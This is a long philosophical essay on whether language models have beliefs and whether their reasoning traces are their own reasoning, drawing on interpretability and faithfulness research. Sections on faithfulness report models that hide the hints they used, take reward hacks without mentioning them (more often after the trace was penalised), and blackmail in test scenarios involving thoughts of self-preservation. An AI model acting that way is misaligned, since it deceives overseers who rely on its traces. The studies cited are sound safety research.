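Many people deny that AI systems have minds, and so deny that they have beliefs. Chalmers avoids this dispute by using what he calls generalized propositional attitudes, which do not require a mind. Even a thermostat has them, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. Researchers can therefore ask what a model represents and aims at without first deciding whether it thinks. But because thermostats have these attitudes too, finding them in a model does not show that it believes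 anything in the ordinary sense. Chalmers treats the question of ordinary belief as a separate project, and expects some disputes about it to be verbal because he thinks several notions are close to what we call "belief".

### What it takes to represent something

An activation has to represent something before it can be a belief. Philosophers disagree about what makes a state represent something, so Goldstein and Levinstein take conditions from several leading theories and argue that language models meet each of them.

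A common requirement is that the state carry information about what it represents. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines this as mutual information, which measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For an internal state $R$ and a feature $z$ of the world,

$$I(R, z) = H(z) - H(z \mid R)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose that $z$ is the colour of a disc, which is equally likely to be black or white, so that the uncertainty is 1 bit. If a state matches the colour 90 percent of the time, whichever colour it is, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the state carries about 0.53 bits of information.

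Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. A probe could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a probe might do this even if the model stored only the moves, provided the probe had learned to compute the board from them. Fodor also requires a representation to have causal powers, and Li and colleagues tested for these by editing the activations so that a square changed colour. The model then predicted moves that suited the altered board.

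Structural theories add that relations among the states must mirror relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found such relations in the Llama 2 models, recovering a rough map of the world from the activations for place names. Behavioural evidence comes from Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who showed GPT-3 sixty pairings of colour names with numerical codes from one part of the spectrum, then asked it to name colours from another. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent when they shuffled the pairings at random. When they instead rotated the whole colour space, which preserved the relations between colours but made individual pairings unlikely to match anything in the training text, the score was 36 percent. Yetman takes this as evidence that the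 model had learned the structure of colour space, since memorised pairings would not explain the result.

Teleological theories hold that a state's content depends on what the state is for. Toads have a state that responds to small, dark, moving things. Evolution favoured toads with this state because it helped them catch flies, so its function is to detect such things. Training also keeps what works, though it adjusts weights to reduce errors, whereas mutations are random. Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference is unimportant because both processes create a distinction between working properly and malfunctioning. They also respond to the objection that developers train models only to predict the next word, arguing that representing the world can be a means to that end. For example, some grasp of physics makes it easier to predict the words of a physics textbook.

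Fodor also requires that representations produce behaviour in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. This condition is the closest to Stich's test of integration, and the evidence for it is more mixed. Othello-GPT may choose its moves by thousands of narrow rules, and some models that have learned "A is B" cannot produce "B is A". Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that in such cases the representations may exist but be highly complex and sensitive to context.

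Yetman proposes that a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state has a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. A map of Toronto meets the second condition if someone can use it to find her way, but not if she can only use it to soak up spilled milk. A state that meets these conditions may still not be a belief. Yetman's paradigm cases of representation are subpersonal, such as the feature detectors of early vision, and Yetman takes no position on whether a model's representations are beliefs. Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein have proposed further criteria for belief, including accuracy and coherence.

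### Stable enough to guide action

Goldstein and Levinstein do not conclude that language models have beliefs. On nearly every theory, someone who believes something is disposed to act on it, but a small change in a prompt's wording can change what a model does. They consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. If a representation guides behaviour under one wording but not another, it may lack the role a belief should have.

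They sketch two possible replies. Each session might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, so a model that plays chess in one session and writes poems in the next has not changed its mind. Or the model might have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people without believing them.

Chalmers's distinction suggests a more modest reply. He thinks that a model whose verdict changes with the prompt may be making different judgements at different times, and so lack a stable belief. That counts against a dispositional belief in the weights, but it does not rule out an occurrent judgement in the activations. Someone unsure about a restaurant may think it overpriced on Monday and good value on Friday, and both are real judgements. To count as a judgement, the activation would still have to guide what the model does at that moment.

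Coding agents provide better evidence of action than single answers, because they divide a task into steps, run tests and revise their plans when the tests fail. It is natural to say that such an agent believes a file contains a bug. Goldstein and Levinstein hesitate here too, partly because the agent's goals come from the user's prompt, and partly because training may give a model a patchwork of tendencies without a clear order of priority. The first reason is a weak objection to belief, since a decorator who paints a wall the colour the client wants can still form his own belief that the wall is damp. The second is more serious, because the agent may have no single set of aims that its representations help it pursue.

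Goldstein and Levinstein think the question is easier for representationalists than for interpretationists, because researchers can examine everything that happens inside a model and find out what its representations do.

### From Dallas to Austin

Representationalists can examine in detail how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" when prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation in their more readable stand-in for the model. They found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated others that favour naming a capital, and together these promoted "Austin". This suggests that the model had not just memorised the answer from a similar sentence, although a shortcut also operated alongside the two steps.

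The researchers then tested the explanation in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the capital-naming features hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the capital-naming features, the model gave completions that were not capitals.

For the main test, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features that stood for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Claude answered "Sacramento". They made other swaps too, some of which needed stronger activation. In those cases, the new features did not stand for a US state.

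When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", the correct capital for California. This is stronger evidence than if they had only damaged the Texas features and seen the answer change, which would have shown just that those features mattered. In Yetman's terms, the model exploited the information in a way that was relevant to its content. The swap does not show that the Texas features alone produce the answer in an ordinary run, since the shortcut also contributes. But it does show that an internal state the model never put into words can represent Texas and help determine the answer because it represents Texas.

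What the model represented about Texas is less clear. Chalmers distinguishes concepts from propositions: a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Similarly, active Texas features do not amount to the thought that Dallas is in Texas. The Dallas features activate the features for the right state, and the model then gives that state's capital. This is some evidence for the thought, although the swap replaced only the concept of Texas.

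The model might have represented that Dallas is in Texas without believing it. Someone can suppose that Dallas is in California and work out that its state capital would be Sacramento. If a prompt that began "Suppose that Dallas is in California" activated the California features in much the same way, those features alone would not distinguish a belief from a supposition. On Fodor's theory, the difference would lie in the system's relation to the representation. One way to look for it is to check what else changes after the swap. A model that had come to believe that Dallas is in California should also give different answers about which governor the city's residents elect and which laws they live under, and we cannot infer those answers from "Sacramento" alone.

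The steps could also be associative. The word "Dallas" may bring Texas to mind, and "Texas" together with "capital" may bring up "Austin". The separate contribution of the capital-naming features rules out a simple chain from one word to the next, but an association can have more than one cue. Someone who hears "river" and "money" together may think of a bank without inferring anything.

The swap also doesn't show whether the state belongs to the system or only to a part of it. If the comparison with early vision holds, the step to Texas is an inference by part of the network, and only its result belongs to the system. A representationalist would reply that there is little reason to assign the state only to a part if the system can use the information for many purposes, and in deciding what to say and do. The experiment found one such use.

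### Representing without believing

*Are language models rational?*, by Thomas Hofweber and colleagues, grants that a model's states may represent the world rather than merely carry information the way tree rings do, but objects that representations need not be beliefs. Truth is part of the standard of correctness for belief, but not for imagining. If a man imagines that he is the head chef of a French restaurant, nothing is wrong with his imagining just because he isn't. If he believes it, his belief is defective simply because it is false, however much it helps his confidence in the kitchen.

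Hofweber and colleagues argue that a different standard of correctness applies to the internal states of a model with only basic training on text. The model's task is to assign the right probabilities to the next token, and its states are correct insofar as they help with this. The model might do this by representing the world, perhaps accurately. But if a simpler, false picture of the world predicted the text better, a model that used it would be doing what it was supposed to do.

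This directly challenges Goldstein and Levinstein's reply that representing the world can be a means to predicting words. A representationalist can respond that human beliefs are in a similar position. Natural selection favours what helps animals survive and reproduce, and true beliefs are useful for that. But we don't conclude that a false belief is working properly whenever it helps someone have children. If a brain state can have the function of tracking the truth because doing so was useful for something else, it seems that an activation can too.

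The comparison is weaker where the text to be predicted is false. Much of the text that models learn from is fiction or was written by people who were mistaken, so a model has to predict false sentences as well as true ones. A state that helps it predict what the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell would write about light ought to represent the aether as real. Some activations may therefore have the function of tracking what is true, and others of tracking what a writer would say. That would be a reason to examine particular states rather than to rule out belief in every model trained only to predict text.

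The objection also leaves room for beliefs in the models that most people use. Hofweber and colleagues accept that a model's states can acquire truth as their standard when developers fine-tune it with human ratings that reward truthful answers, though they admit that the ratings may reward what raters believe is true rather than what is true. A camera could also give states this standard by making them respond to what is in front of it. So could training text that developers had selected for its truth, but not text that was true by accident. Chalmers also notes that fine-tuning typically rewards true answers, and adds that predicting text as well as possible may itself require generally true beliefs.

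A functionalist could question whether this history matters. Two models could have the same weights, even if one acquired them from fine-tuning for truthfulness and the other by a freak accident. The same activations would have the same effects in both. If a state's present role makes it a belief, either both models have the belief or neither does, but if its standard of correctness depends on what training selected it to do, perhaps only the fine-tuned model has the belief. Teleological theories of content face the same problem, so a representationalist who relies on them cannot simply dismiss the history as irrelevant.

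In any case, a state needs more than a standard of accuracy to be a belief. A person's early visual system can wrongly register an edge without her believing that there is one. Similarly, fine-tuning for truthfulness could give the internal state representing Texas the right standard without making it a belief. To be the system's belief, the state would also have to be available when the system answered other questions about Dallas or decided what to do there.

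## The case that the reasoning trace is the system's own reasoning

If a model writes "Dallas is in Texas" in its reasoning trace, every later pass can use the sentence, whether the model next discusses the state's capital, its governor or its laws. The sentence also states a whole proposition, whereas active Texas features might belong to any of several thoughts about the state. So the text may be a better place than the activations to look for the system's thinking. On this view, the forward passes are the machinery that produces the trace, and the system as a whole reasons in the trace.

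### Thinking as something a person does

The view can draw on a theory of human reasoning. Psychologists often distinguish Type 1 thinking, which is fast, automatic and effortless, from Type 2 thinking, which is slow and controlled. Seeing that a friend is upset is Type 1, and working out how to split a bill is Type 2. Psychologists disagree about what fundamentally separates the two. Jonathan Evans thinks it is Type 2 thinking's use of working memory, and Keith Stanovich thinks it is the ability Type 2 thinking gives people to consider hypothetical situations. Frankish (2013), in *Getting to the heart of the dual-systems distinction*, proposes instead that Type 2 thinking is something a person does, like singing, while Type 1 processes happen inside her, like the pumping of blood. He also holds that Type 2 thinking is intentional, by which he means that it responds to the person's beliefs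 and desires.

On this account, people do their slow thinking largely by talking to themselves. Someone packing for a trip silently asks herself what the weather will be like. Her language system interprets the imagined question much as it would a spoken one, and the content becomes available to all her Type 1 processes. One of them retrieves yesterday's forecast. She then tells herself to take a coat, and that instruction has further effects. The thinking is slow because each step takes a cycle of Type 1 activity, and serial because she can rehearse only one utterance at a time. Frankish concludes that Type 2 thinking is at most a "virtual" system, partly made up of Type 1 processing, and that it needs no separate part of the brain.

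Frankish was writing about people, so applying his account to language models is an inference, but the fit is close. A forward pass is fast and automatic, and it leads to a token that is fed back into the network as input, just as a word typed by the user would be. If the model writes a question in its trace, an answer to that question becomes a likely continuation. The same weights produce quick replies and long traces, so the model has no separate component for reasoning. If slow thinking belongs to the person because of how it works, a similar argument seems to support attributing a trace to the whole system.

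It is less clear that writing a trace is intentional, because training has made the model write one before it answers, and a program draws the tokens partly at random. But people don't choose each word of their inner speech either, and much of it comes to them unbidden. They do think on purpose about a certain problem in a certain way. The nearest equivalent in a model would be control over the course of its trace, and models differ in how much they have. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more control than any current model on CoTControl, a benchmark for controlling the chain of thought. For an action to be intentional, though, Frankish also requires that beliefs and desires guide it.

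This requirement is a problem for anyone who thinks that all of the system's beliefs are in the trace. Suppose a model writes a line of algebra because it wants to solve an equation and believes that factoring will help. If it wrote that belief down earlier, writing it down was also an intentional action, explained by further beliefs, so some beliefs must be outside the text. Frankish accepts the parallel point about people. He counts the conclusions of fast thinking as the person's own, along with the beliefs and desires that explain them, and treats only the operations in between as subpersonal. Applied to a language model, his account would make the steps within a pass subpersonal but leave open whether some activations are beliefs.

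Peter Carruthers has argued that, on an account like this, inner speech does not contain real judgements or decisions. If a man tells himself "I'll take the train", he will take it only if other processes interpret the sentence and act on it, so the sentence has not yet settled anything. A model can likewise write "so the answer is 35" and then go on to doubt it. Frankish replies that such decisions are virtual and consist partly in the underlying attitudes that give the words their effect. For a trace, this suggests that a written conclusion is the system's judgement only if later passes treat the matter as settled, which we can't learn from the sentence alone.

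### Drayson's objection

Drayson thinks the two types of thinking don't correspond to two levels. *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction* (Drayson, 2012) starts from two ways of explaining things. We can explain why a window broke by citing an earlier event, such as someone throwing a stone, and why glass shatters the way it does by citing its molecular structure. Everyday psychology explains what a person did by citing earlier events, namely what she had been thinking, while subpersonal psychology explains how she is able to think such things by citing her parts.

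Drayson has since objected that dual-process theory explains both types of thinking in terms of parts of the person. Psychologists usually describe Type 1 processes as parallel, non-symbolic processing in evolutionarily older brain areas, and Type 2 processes as sequential, symbolic processing in newer ones. Both descriptions are subpersonal, and both help explain things people do. A woman who sees at once that her friend is upset recognises it herself, just as she would if she worked it out from clues.

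By the same reasoning, a chatbot that answers "Austin" immediately gives the answer just as much as one that writes three lines first. We can also describe the longer process purely as a mechanism, in which software draws a token, appends it and runs the network again. We would then have no special reason to place the trace at the personal level.

The objection works against the claim that only slow, explicit thinking produces conclusions that belong to the system. That claim oddly implies that a chatbot would judge that a sum comes to 95 with its trace switched on but merely emit a number with it switched off, even if it could say and do all the same things with the result. The objection is less effective against Frankish, who doesn't define Type 2 thinking by brain areas and can agree that the woman recognised her friend's mood herself. He denies only that she performed the steps that led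 her there. If asked how she knew, she may be able to say only that she could see it. A person who works something out in words can name the steps, because taking them was part of what she did.

### Steps that can be wrong

We can also argue, without any theory of two types of thinking, that the trace is the system's own reasoning. Suppose a user asks how many days there are from 28 January to 3 March 2028. The model writes that three days remain in January, February has 28 and March adds three, for a total of 34. Then it writes that 2028 is a leap year, so February has 29 days and the total is 35.

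The sentence about the leap year is a reason to change the number for February, and the new number is a reason to change the total. A reader can identify which step was wrong, and here the model corrected it itself. The correction also seems to have changed the answer, because without it the model would probably have answered 34. We recognise reasoning in a pupil's exercise book by the same signs. McDowell thought explanations by belief should show that what they explain is reasonable. The leap-year sentence does this for the answer 35, unlike a list of active features.

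Chalmers compares traces to human thinking aloud, in which the spoken steps feed back into the person's reasoning. He adds that traces come "pre-interpreted", because they are in ordinary language and state whole propositions, sometimes with goals and probabilities. A reader can see from the trace that the model took February to have 28 days, without training a probe. A trace can also mark a supposition with the word "suppose", while the California features in the Dallas experiment might be active whether the model believes something or only supposes it.

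However, a system doesn't count as a reasoner just because its sentences support one another. The sentences in a printed proof do that too, and the page doesn't reason. In a reasoner, the support one sentence gives a later one has to help explain why the later one appears. People who think language models work only by association would say that "leap year" leads the model to write "29" without serving as a reason for it.

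Random sampling is another difficulty. If "28" and "29" were almost equally likely, the mistake about February may be due more to the sampling program than to anything the model took to be true. But later passes process the number whatever its origin, and may either use it as a premise or reject it as a mistake. People, too, sometimes say a wrong number to themselves and catch it a moment later.

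The architecture also gives a reason to expect traces to affect answers. A result from the upper layers can return to the lowest ones only as a written token, so the model could not complete a long enough calculation without using the text. It might still carry a result forward in some feature of the wording unrelated to what the words mean. The trace counts as the reasoning we read in it only if it has its effects through the meaning of its sentences.

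### The trace as narration

Šekrst says of language models that the trace "was never really their own reasoning in the first place". She describes it as a verbal product that the model generates after the computation behind the answer, alongside it, or only very partially through it. She suggests that a strong model can often solve a problem internally and then write a plausible explanation, like a press release issued after a decision. Training encourages this because human raters reward reasons that sound careful and acceptable.

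Šekrst compares language models with patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. When Michael Gazzaniga and his colleagues showed the word "walk" only to such a patient's right hemisphere, the patient would get up and walk. The left hemisphere, which controls speech, had no access to the instruction, yet the patient confidently explained that he wanted to get a drink. Šekrst finds the same structure in a model that picks an answer because of a hint in its prompt, then writes a tidy derivation that omits the hint.

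Some theories hold that a conscious self depends on a partly inaccurate story about the processes beneath it. Šekrst argues that making traces accurate would remove the feature these theories look for, though she does not claim that models are conscious. Someone who accepts such a theory could regard an inaccurate trace as more like a person's self-understanding than an accurate trace would be. Calling the trace a narration therefore does not show that it is below the personal level.

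On the narration view, the trace must accompany some other process. Šekrst identifies this process with the internal states of a forward pass, such as Claude's plan for the word "rabbit". She confines that state to one pass, but she also says it shapes the several words before the rhyme. It can shape them only if the cache carries the plan forward or later passes construct it again. Either way, the process that leads to the rhyme extends over many passes and includes the words chosen along the way.

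Longer reasoning is similar. Once the model has read the prompt, a trace of 2,000 tokens takes about 2,000 passes, and those passes are all the computation the network does in that time, so no second process works out the answer beside them. Other computation can happen "alongside" the trace only in the sense that the passes that write one thing also carry information about another. For example, a pass in the middle of an algebraic step might already contain a good guess at the result. But the passes that write the trace can also draw on the keys and values stored from the hint, whereas the patient's left hemisphere had no such connection to the word "walk". A trace's failure to mention a hint therefore needs a different explanation from the patient's mistake.

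The research that Šekrst cites also only partly supports the comparison of a trace to a press release. Tamera Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into traces or paraphrased them, and found that models vary widely in how much they rely on what they have written. Larger and more capable models seemed to produce less faithful reasoning. Anish Sathyanarayanan and colleagues reported in 2026 that answers often didn't depend on the content of the trace and that its influence was limited to narrow stretches, but that this influence was stronger on problems that required more computation and in models tuned specifically for reasoning. Martin Tutek and colleagues removed the information in individual steps from a model's weights, and found that some steps affected the prediction and others did not. The trace may therefore be part of the system's actual reasoning on hard problems, even if it is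 only a press release on easy ones.

### Causing an answer and explaining it

Discussions of faithfulness often confuse whether a trace helps to produce the answer with whether it gives a true account of what produced it. The answers to these two questions can differ. Suppose a juror dislikes the defendant's manner, so she spends a long time on the gaps in his alibi and votes to convict. She would have voted to acquit if the gaps had an innocent explanation, so her argument helped to cause her vote. But it leaves out the dislike that made her look so hard at the alibi.

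Most sentences in a trace aren't about the model. "February has 29 days" is about February, just as a mathematician's rough working is about numbers, not her brain. Such a sentence can be false, but not about its own causes. It can mislead readers about what influenced the answer only if they assume the trace lists every influence. Chalmers therefore treats incompleteness and inaccuracy as separate failings.

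Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured one kind of omission in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without one of six types of hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the options. When adding a hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, the researchers checked whether the trace acknowledged using the hint. For many combinations of model and hint type, it did so less than 20 percent of the time. The average across hint types was 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek R1. Training that rewarded correct answers made the traces more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. Models that learned to exploit flaws in their scoring also seldom mentioned doing so in their traces, though nobody had trained them against a monitor that read those traces.

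These experiments compare answers with and without the hint but don't test what happens when the trace is removed, so they show that traces omit causes of the answer, not that traces have no effect on it. The hint might bypass the written reasoning entirely, or it might change the answer by biasing that reasoning, as the juror's dislike biased hers.

Resampling can help to tell these apart. In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar and colleagues interrupted traces at a particular sentence and had the model continue from there many times. They could then see how the outcome changed when the model happened to write something else at that point. In a simplified form, the effect of a sentence $s$ on an answer $A$, given the trace $c$ so far, is

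$$\mathrm{effect}(s) = P(A \mid c, s) - P(A \mid c, s')$$

where $s'$ is a sentence with a different meaning that the model itself produced in the same place. If 80 of 100 continuations reach $A$ with the original sentence and 50 of 100 without it, the effect is 30 percentage points.

Macar and colleagues found that replacing a sentence with a handwritten one had smaller and less stable effects than resampling it. A model may ignore a sentence that it would never have written. If the sentence is deleted instead, the model may make the same point again a few lines later. The researchers therefore resampled repeatedly to keep the point from coming back, and measured the sentence's resilience by how hard this was. Statements that planned the next steps were hard to remove and had large effects once they were gone. A point that the model keeps returning to is also unlikely to be an accident of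 one random draw.

Some stated reasons had little effect on what the model did. The researchers used scenarios in which a model acting as a company's agent can resort to blackmail. Its trace sometimes includes thoughts of self-preservation, but resampling those sentences had only a small effect on whether the model blackmailed anyone. The narration view describes cases like this, where a reader would naturally take the sentences for the motive because they come before the act and would explain it.

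The hints gave a different result. When a hint affected the answer but was never mentioned in the trace, it subtly influenced the reasoning, and this influence accumulated as the trace went on. The influence persisted even when the researchers removed the hint partway through. So the trace carried the hint's influence towards the answer without any mention of it, much as the juror's argument carried her dislike. In cases like these, a low rate of disclosure is compatible with the trace being a real part of the reasoning, and does not support the idea that the model decided first and wrote afterwards.

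### Penalising what the model writes

Developers can also change what a trace discloses about a behaviour without stopping the behaviour. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were reward hacks, ways of scoring well without properly doing the task. Cheng quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. The share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. Words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more common. In a comparable run after Google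 had hidden the model's thoughts, mentions of hacks stayed roughly constant, which suggests that pressure on the trace caused the decline.

If those features of the solutions reflect the number of hacks, there were about 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to about 80. The model still disclosed most of its hacks, but it had evidently learned to use many more without mentioning them.

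The model therefore didn't need to mention a hack to carry it out. The figures don't show how much the rest of the trace contributed to the silent hacks. If the trace is where the system reasons, one could treat a silent hack as something like a habit. A driver who turns towards the office on a Saturday out of habit has not decided to go to work, so her mistake doesn't show that she decides things without thinking. This is plausible for a simple hack that the model has used many times, but much less so for an elaborate one that takes several steps to devise. In that case the model must either have worked out the steps without writing them down or have written them in words that the measurements didn't detect.

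Penalties also show a difference between traces and inner speech. If a teacher punishes a child for muttering while he works, the child can still talk to himself silently without the teacher hearing. Developers can read a model's trace and train on it, so the same text is both the model's working and something for others to judge. The control over traces that CoTControl measures makes writing a trace more like a deliberate action, but it could also make it easier for a model to leave something out.

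### Confabulation in people

People without brain injuries also give false explanations of what they do. In a 1977 experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40 percent of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12 percent the one on the far left. The shoppers explained their choices by things like the knit and the quality, and nobody gave the position as a reason.

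The shoppers were wrong about why they had made a particular choice, but they could still reason about stockings, for example by comparing prices or changing their minds on finding a hole. If someone's stated considerations never affected what she did, we would eventually regard her deliberating as a performance, even if she sincerely believed in it. If we judge models by the same standard, unfaithful traces are compatible with real reasoning, but traces that never affect what the model does are not. Someone who reads a trace to find out why a model acted as it did still needs the trace to be faithful, and may want to check it against a probe.

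The shoppers explained their choices only afterward, and only because someone asked. The closest parallel in a language model is Claude's claim to have carried the 1, which also came after the answer. A trace comes before the answer, so it could affect the answer. But sentences in the same trace can differ in how much they affect it, as the planning statements and the thoughts of self-preservation did, so the claim that a trace is the system's own reasoning may be true of only some of its sentences.

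## The case that the distinction does not sort states at all

The positions so far all assume that each of a model's states belongs either to the whole system or to the machinery beneath it. Some philosophers think this misunderstands the distinction, which they take to sort what we say about a mind. On their view, it makes no sense to ask whether an activation is subpersonal, because only a description of it could be.

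In the mock Darwin experiment, the probe scored sentences about things like the luminiferous aether slightly closer to false sentences than to true ones. Suppose that, for one sentence affirming the aether, the activation really does track that the sentence is false. This "aether activation" can serve as a test case.

### Two kinds of explanation

Drayson holds that the distinction is mainly between two kinds of explanation, one citing what a person was thinking and the other what her parts do. To get from two kinds of explanation to two kinds of state, we also need a theory of what the explanations refer to, and the available theories give very different results. Some philosophers think that believing something is just standing in a relation to a proposition, so explanations that mention beliefs don't refer to internal states. John Bickle thinks that explanations in terms of psychological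 parts only show neuroscientists where to look, and that there are no subpersonal psychological states to find. If Fodor or Lycan is right, the two kinds of explanation refer to some of the same states, so calling one of these states "subpersonal" doesn't distinguish it from a belief.

Suppose a user asks the model, out of character, whether the aether exists, and it says no. One person explains the reply by saying the model took the claim to be false. Another explains how the model can tell true claims from false ones, by describing how attention heads and feed-forward steps build up the aether activation. On a view like Fodor's, both could be talking about that activation. A follower of Drayson would ask what someone is trying to explain by citing the activation, rather than which level it is on. Experiments can help show whether the explanation is true, but not that the activation is subpersonal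 in itself.

Drayson thinks that people who call a state subpersonal often mean that it is subdoxastic. Uriah Kriegel, for example, discusses the hypothesis that the brain processes visual input along two pathways. He calls the representations in the first pathway, which guides quick movements, subpersonal, and those in the second potentially personal. Yet both pathways belong to a theory of the brain's parts. They differ because only the second has states that correspond to everyday mental states, such as consciously seeing something.

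The same applies to Claude's workspace and the grammatical processing outside it. Researchers found both by studying the network's parts. If only the workspace contains good candidates for belief, that is because of what its contents do. Much of the earlier dispute about access and integration therefore remains, as a dispute about which states are beliefs.

### What a statement is openly about

Dänzer also thinks that the distinction sorts descriptions of the mind rather than its states, but applies it first to statements, because explanations consist of them. Suppose Paul can reliably identify flying mammals because he knows that bats are the only ones and what bats look like. This explanation is plainly about Paul, but it seems to cite what he knows at the time, whereas Drayson requires personal explanations to cite earlier events. Conversely, some linguists explain how a hearer arrives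 at what a speaker said by describing a series of steps in specialised subsystems. They cite earlier events, but only events in the hearer's parts. Lindsey and colleagues' explanation of how Claude got from "Dallas" to "Austin" has this form too, and it would be hard to accept a version of the distinction that didn't count it as subpersonal.

Dänzer sorts statements into levels by their subject matter. Personal-level statements are about a person's mental events or intentional actions, and subpersonal-level statements are about a person's parts or internal organisation. A statement's grammatical subject doesn't determine its level. For example, "Paul is in such-and-such a neural state" has the whole man as its subject but describes his insides.

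This creates a difficulty, because some functionalists think that "Paul believes that snow is white" just means that Paul has an internal state with that content and the right role. If they are right, the statement is about his internal organisation. Dänzer doesn't want the classification to depend on whether they are right, and so counts only what a statement is "transparently" about, meaning what is obvious to anyone who fully understands it. The statement about Paul is obviously about what he believes, but not obviously about his internal organisation, since some philosophers who fully understand it deny that it is.

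By this standard, "the model believes that the aether does not exist" is a personal-level statement, if "person" covers any whole cognitive system. "The vector after layer 40 falls on the false side of the probe's boundary" is a subpersonal-level statement. "The model's belief that the aether does not exist consists in this vector" combines the two levels, and the definition allows it to be true. We then have to ask how the fact about the vector bears on whether the model has the belief.

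Some statements about language models are hard to classify. "The model represents the sentence as false" could be about the network or the whole chatbot, and people use "represents" for both. A reader who takes it to be about the network may accept it based on a probe's results, while one who takes it to be about the chatbot may want to know what else the chatbot does. They need to settle what the statement is about before they can agree on what would support it.

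The definition also counts "Paul has a tear in his right calf muscle" as subpersonal. Dänzer accepts this result, partly because it would be hard and controversial to say which parts of the body matter to the mind. A statement about a faulty memory chip in a server could count as subpersonal in the same way. Calling a description of the aether activation subpersonal therefore doesn't imply that the activation falls short of belief, or even that it has anything to do with belief.

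### Pain, reasons and awareness

Drayson and Dänzer both want to stay close to what Dennett meant in 1969, but they disagree about what that was. Drayson says Dennett was defending psychologists who ascribed mental capacities to parts of people. Dänzer replies that Dennett emphatically rejected this practice in his 1969 book. Dennett allowed there that events in the nervous system have content, but he accepted explanations in terms of little agents in the head only later, as his 1978 writings show. Hornsby (2000) also thinks he changed his mind in the 1970s, and prefers his earlier view.

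Drayson also thinks that philosophers such as McDowell, who treat the personal level as autonomous, are really using Wilfrid Sellars's distinction between a space of reasons and a space of causes. If so, they and the functionalists are not giving rival answers to the interface problem, because they aren't talking about the same two levels. *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation*, a paper for a conference in June 2026, argues that they are talking about the same two levels, because Dennett's book supports both approaches and a third.

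Dennett confines pain to the personal level, as an autonomist would, but looks for a person's reasons among the events that cause her actions, much as Fodor would. He revises the everyday concept of awareness, replacing "aware" with two terms. One applies if a content reaches the part of the person that produces speech, and the other if the content is directing her current behaviour.

Dennett wasn't writing about language models, but we can apply each treatment to the aether activation:

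- If belief is like pain, anyone who turns from the model's beliefs to the activation has changed the subject.
- If belief is like acting for a reason, the activation could be the event that makes "the aether does not exist" the model's real reason for a reply, provided that it has this content and helps to cause the reply.
- If we revise the concept of belief as Dennett revised awareness, we need two new terms, one for content that controls what the model asserts and another for content that directs anything else it does, such as the code it writes. The mock Darwin could then believe in the aether in the first sense and not in the second.

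The last option removes the apparent contradiction between the model's statements and the probe's results, but it leaves open which of the new terms to use when deciding whether to trust the model.

*Personal and Subpersonal Explanation* concludes that the distinction is neutral and that there are several legitimate ways of relating the levels. The three examples support the first claim better than the second. Dennett may have treated pain, reasons and awareness differently because they are different, or because he had not yet made up his mind. To show that all three treatments are legitimate, one would have to defend each on its merits.

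### Doing without levels

In *Naturalism Meets the Personal Level*, Rupert recommends giving up the distinction. He lists twelve features that philosophers have associated with the personal level, such as being conscious, belonging to the whole organism and making actions rational. He points out that a list of contrasts doesn't give us two levels. Statues and train cars differ in many ways, but nobody concludes that there is a statue level and a train-car level.

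Rupert mainly objects that philosophers use the distinction to exclude evidence. When someone raises a finding about a mechanism, they dismiss it as irrelevant because it is subpersonal and the question was about the personal level. He thinks nothing in cognitive science supports this. Its best models of intelligent behaviour often mix causes of both sorts, which may interact or contribute separately, without needing to place them on separate levels. These models may well include beliefs, desires and memories, so rejecting the personal level need not mean rejecting beliefs.

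A defender of the distinction could reply that we need the personal level to say what cognitive science is trying to explain, such as our capacity to see or to solve problems. Rupert answers that scientists explain data, for instance how quickly and accurately people respond in an experiment. Talk of capacities can suggest experiments and summarise results, but he finds no evidence that scientists succeed by choosing a worse-fitting model because it better explains a capacity that philosophers have identified by reflection.

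Rupert writes about human minds, but mixed explanations are natural for language models too. To explain why the mock Darwin affirmed the aether, we might cite the user's instructions, the model's training, the sentences already in the transcript and the temperature setting. We would then ask how much the aether activation contributed, and whether it contributes more when the model isn't in character. Whether to call the activation a belief depends partly on how willing we are to revise the meaning of that word. If beliefs by definition belonged to a separate personal level, then on Rupert's view people wouldn't have beliefs either.

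His argument is strongest against people who use the distinction to dismiss interpretability, and weaker against Dänzer, who doesn't claim that the personal level is autonomous. We can put an instruction and an activation in the same explanation and still notice when someone switches from describing the activation to describing what the model believes.

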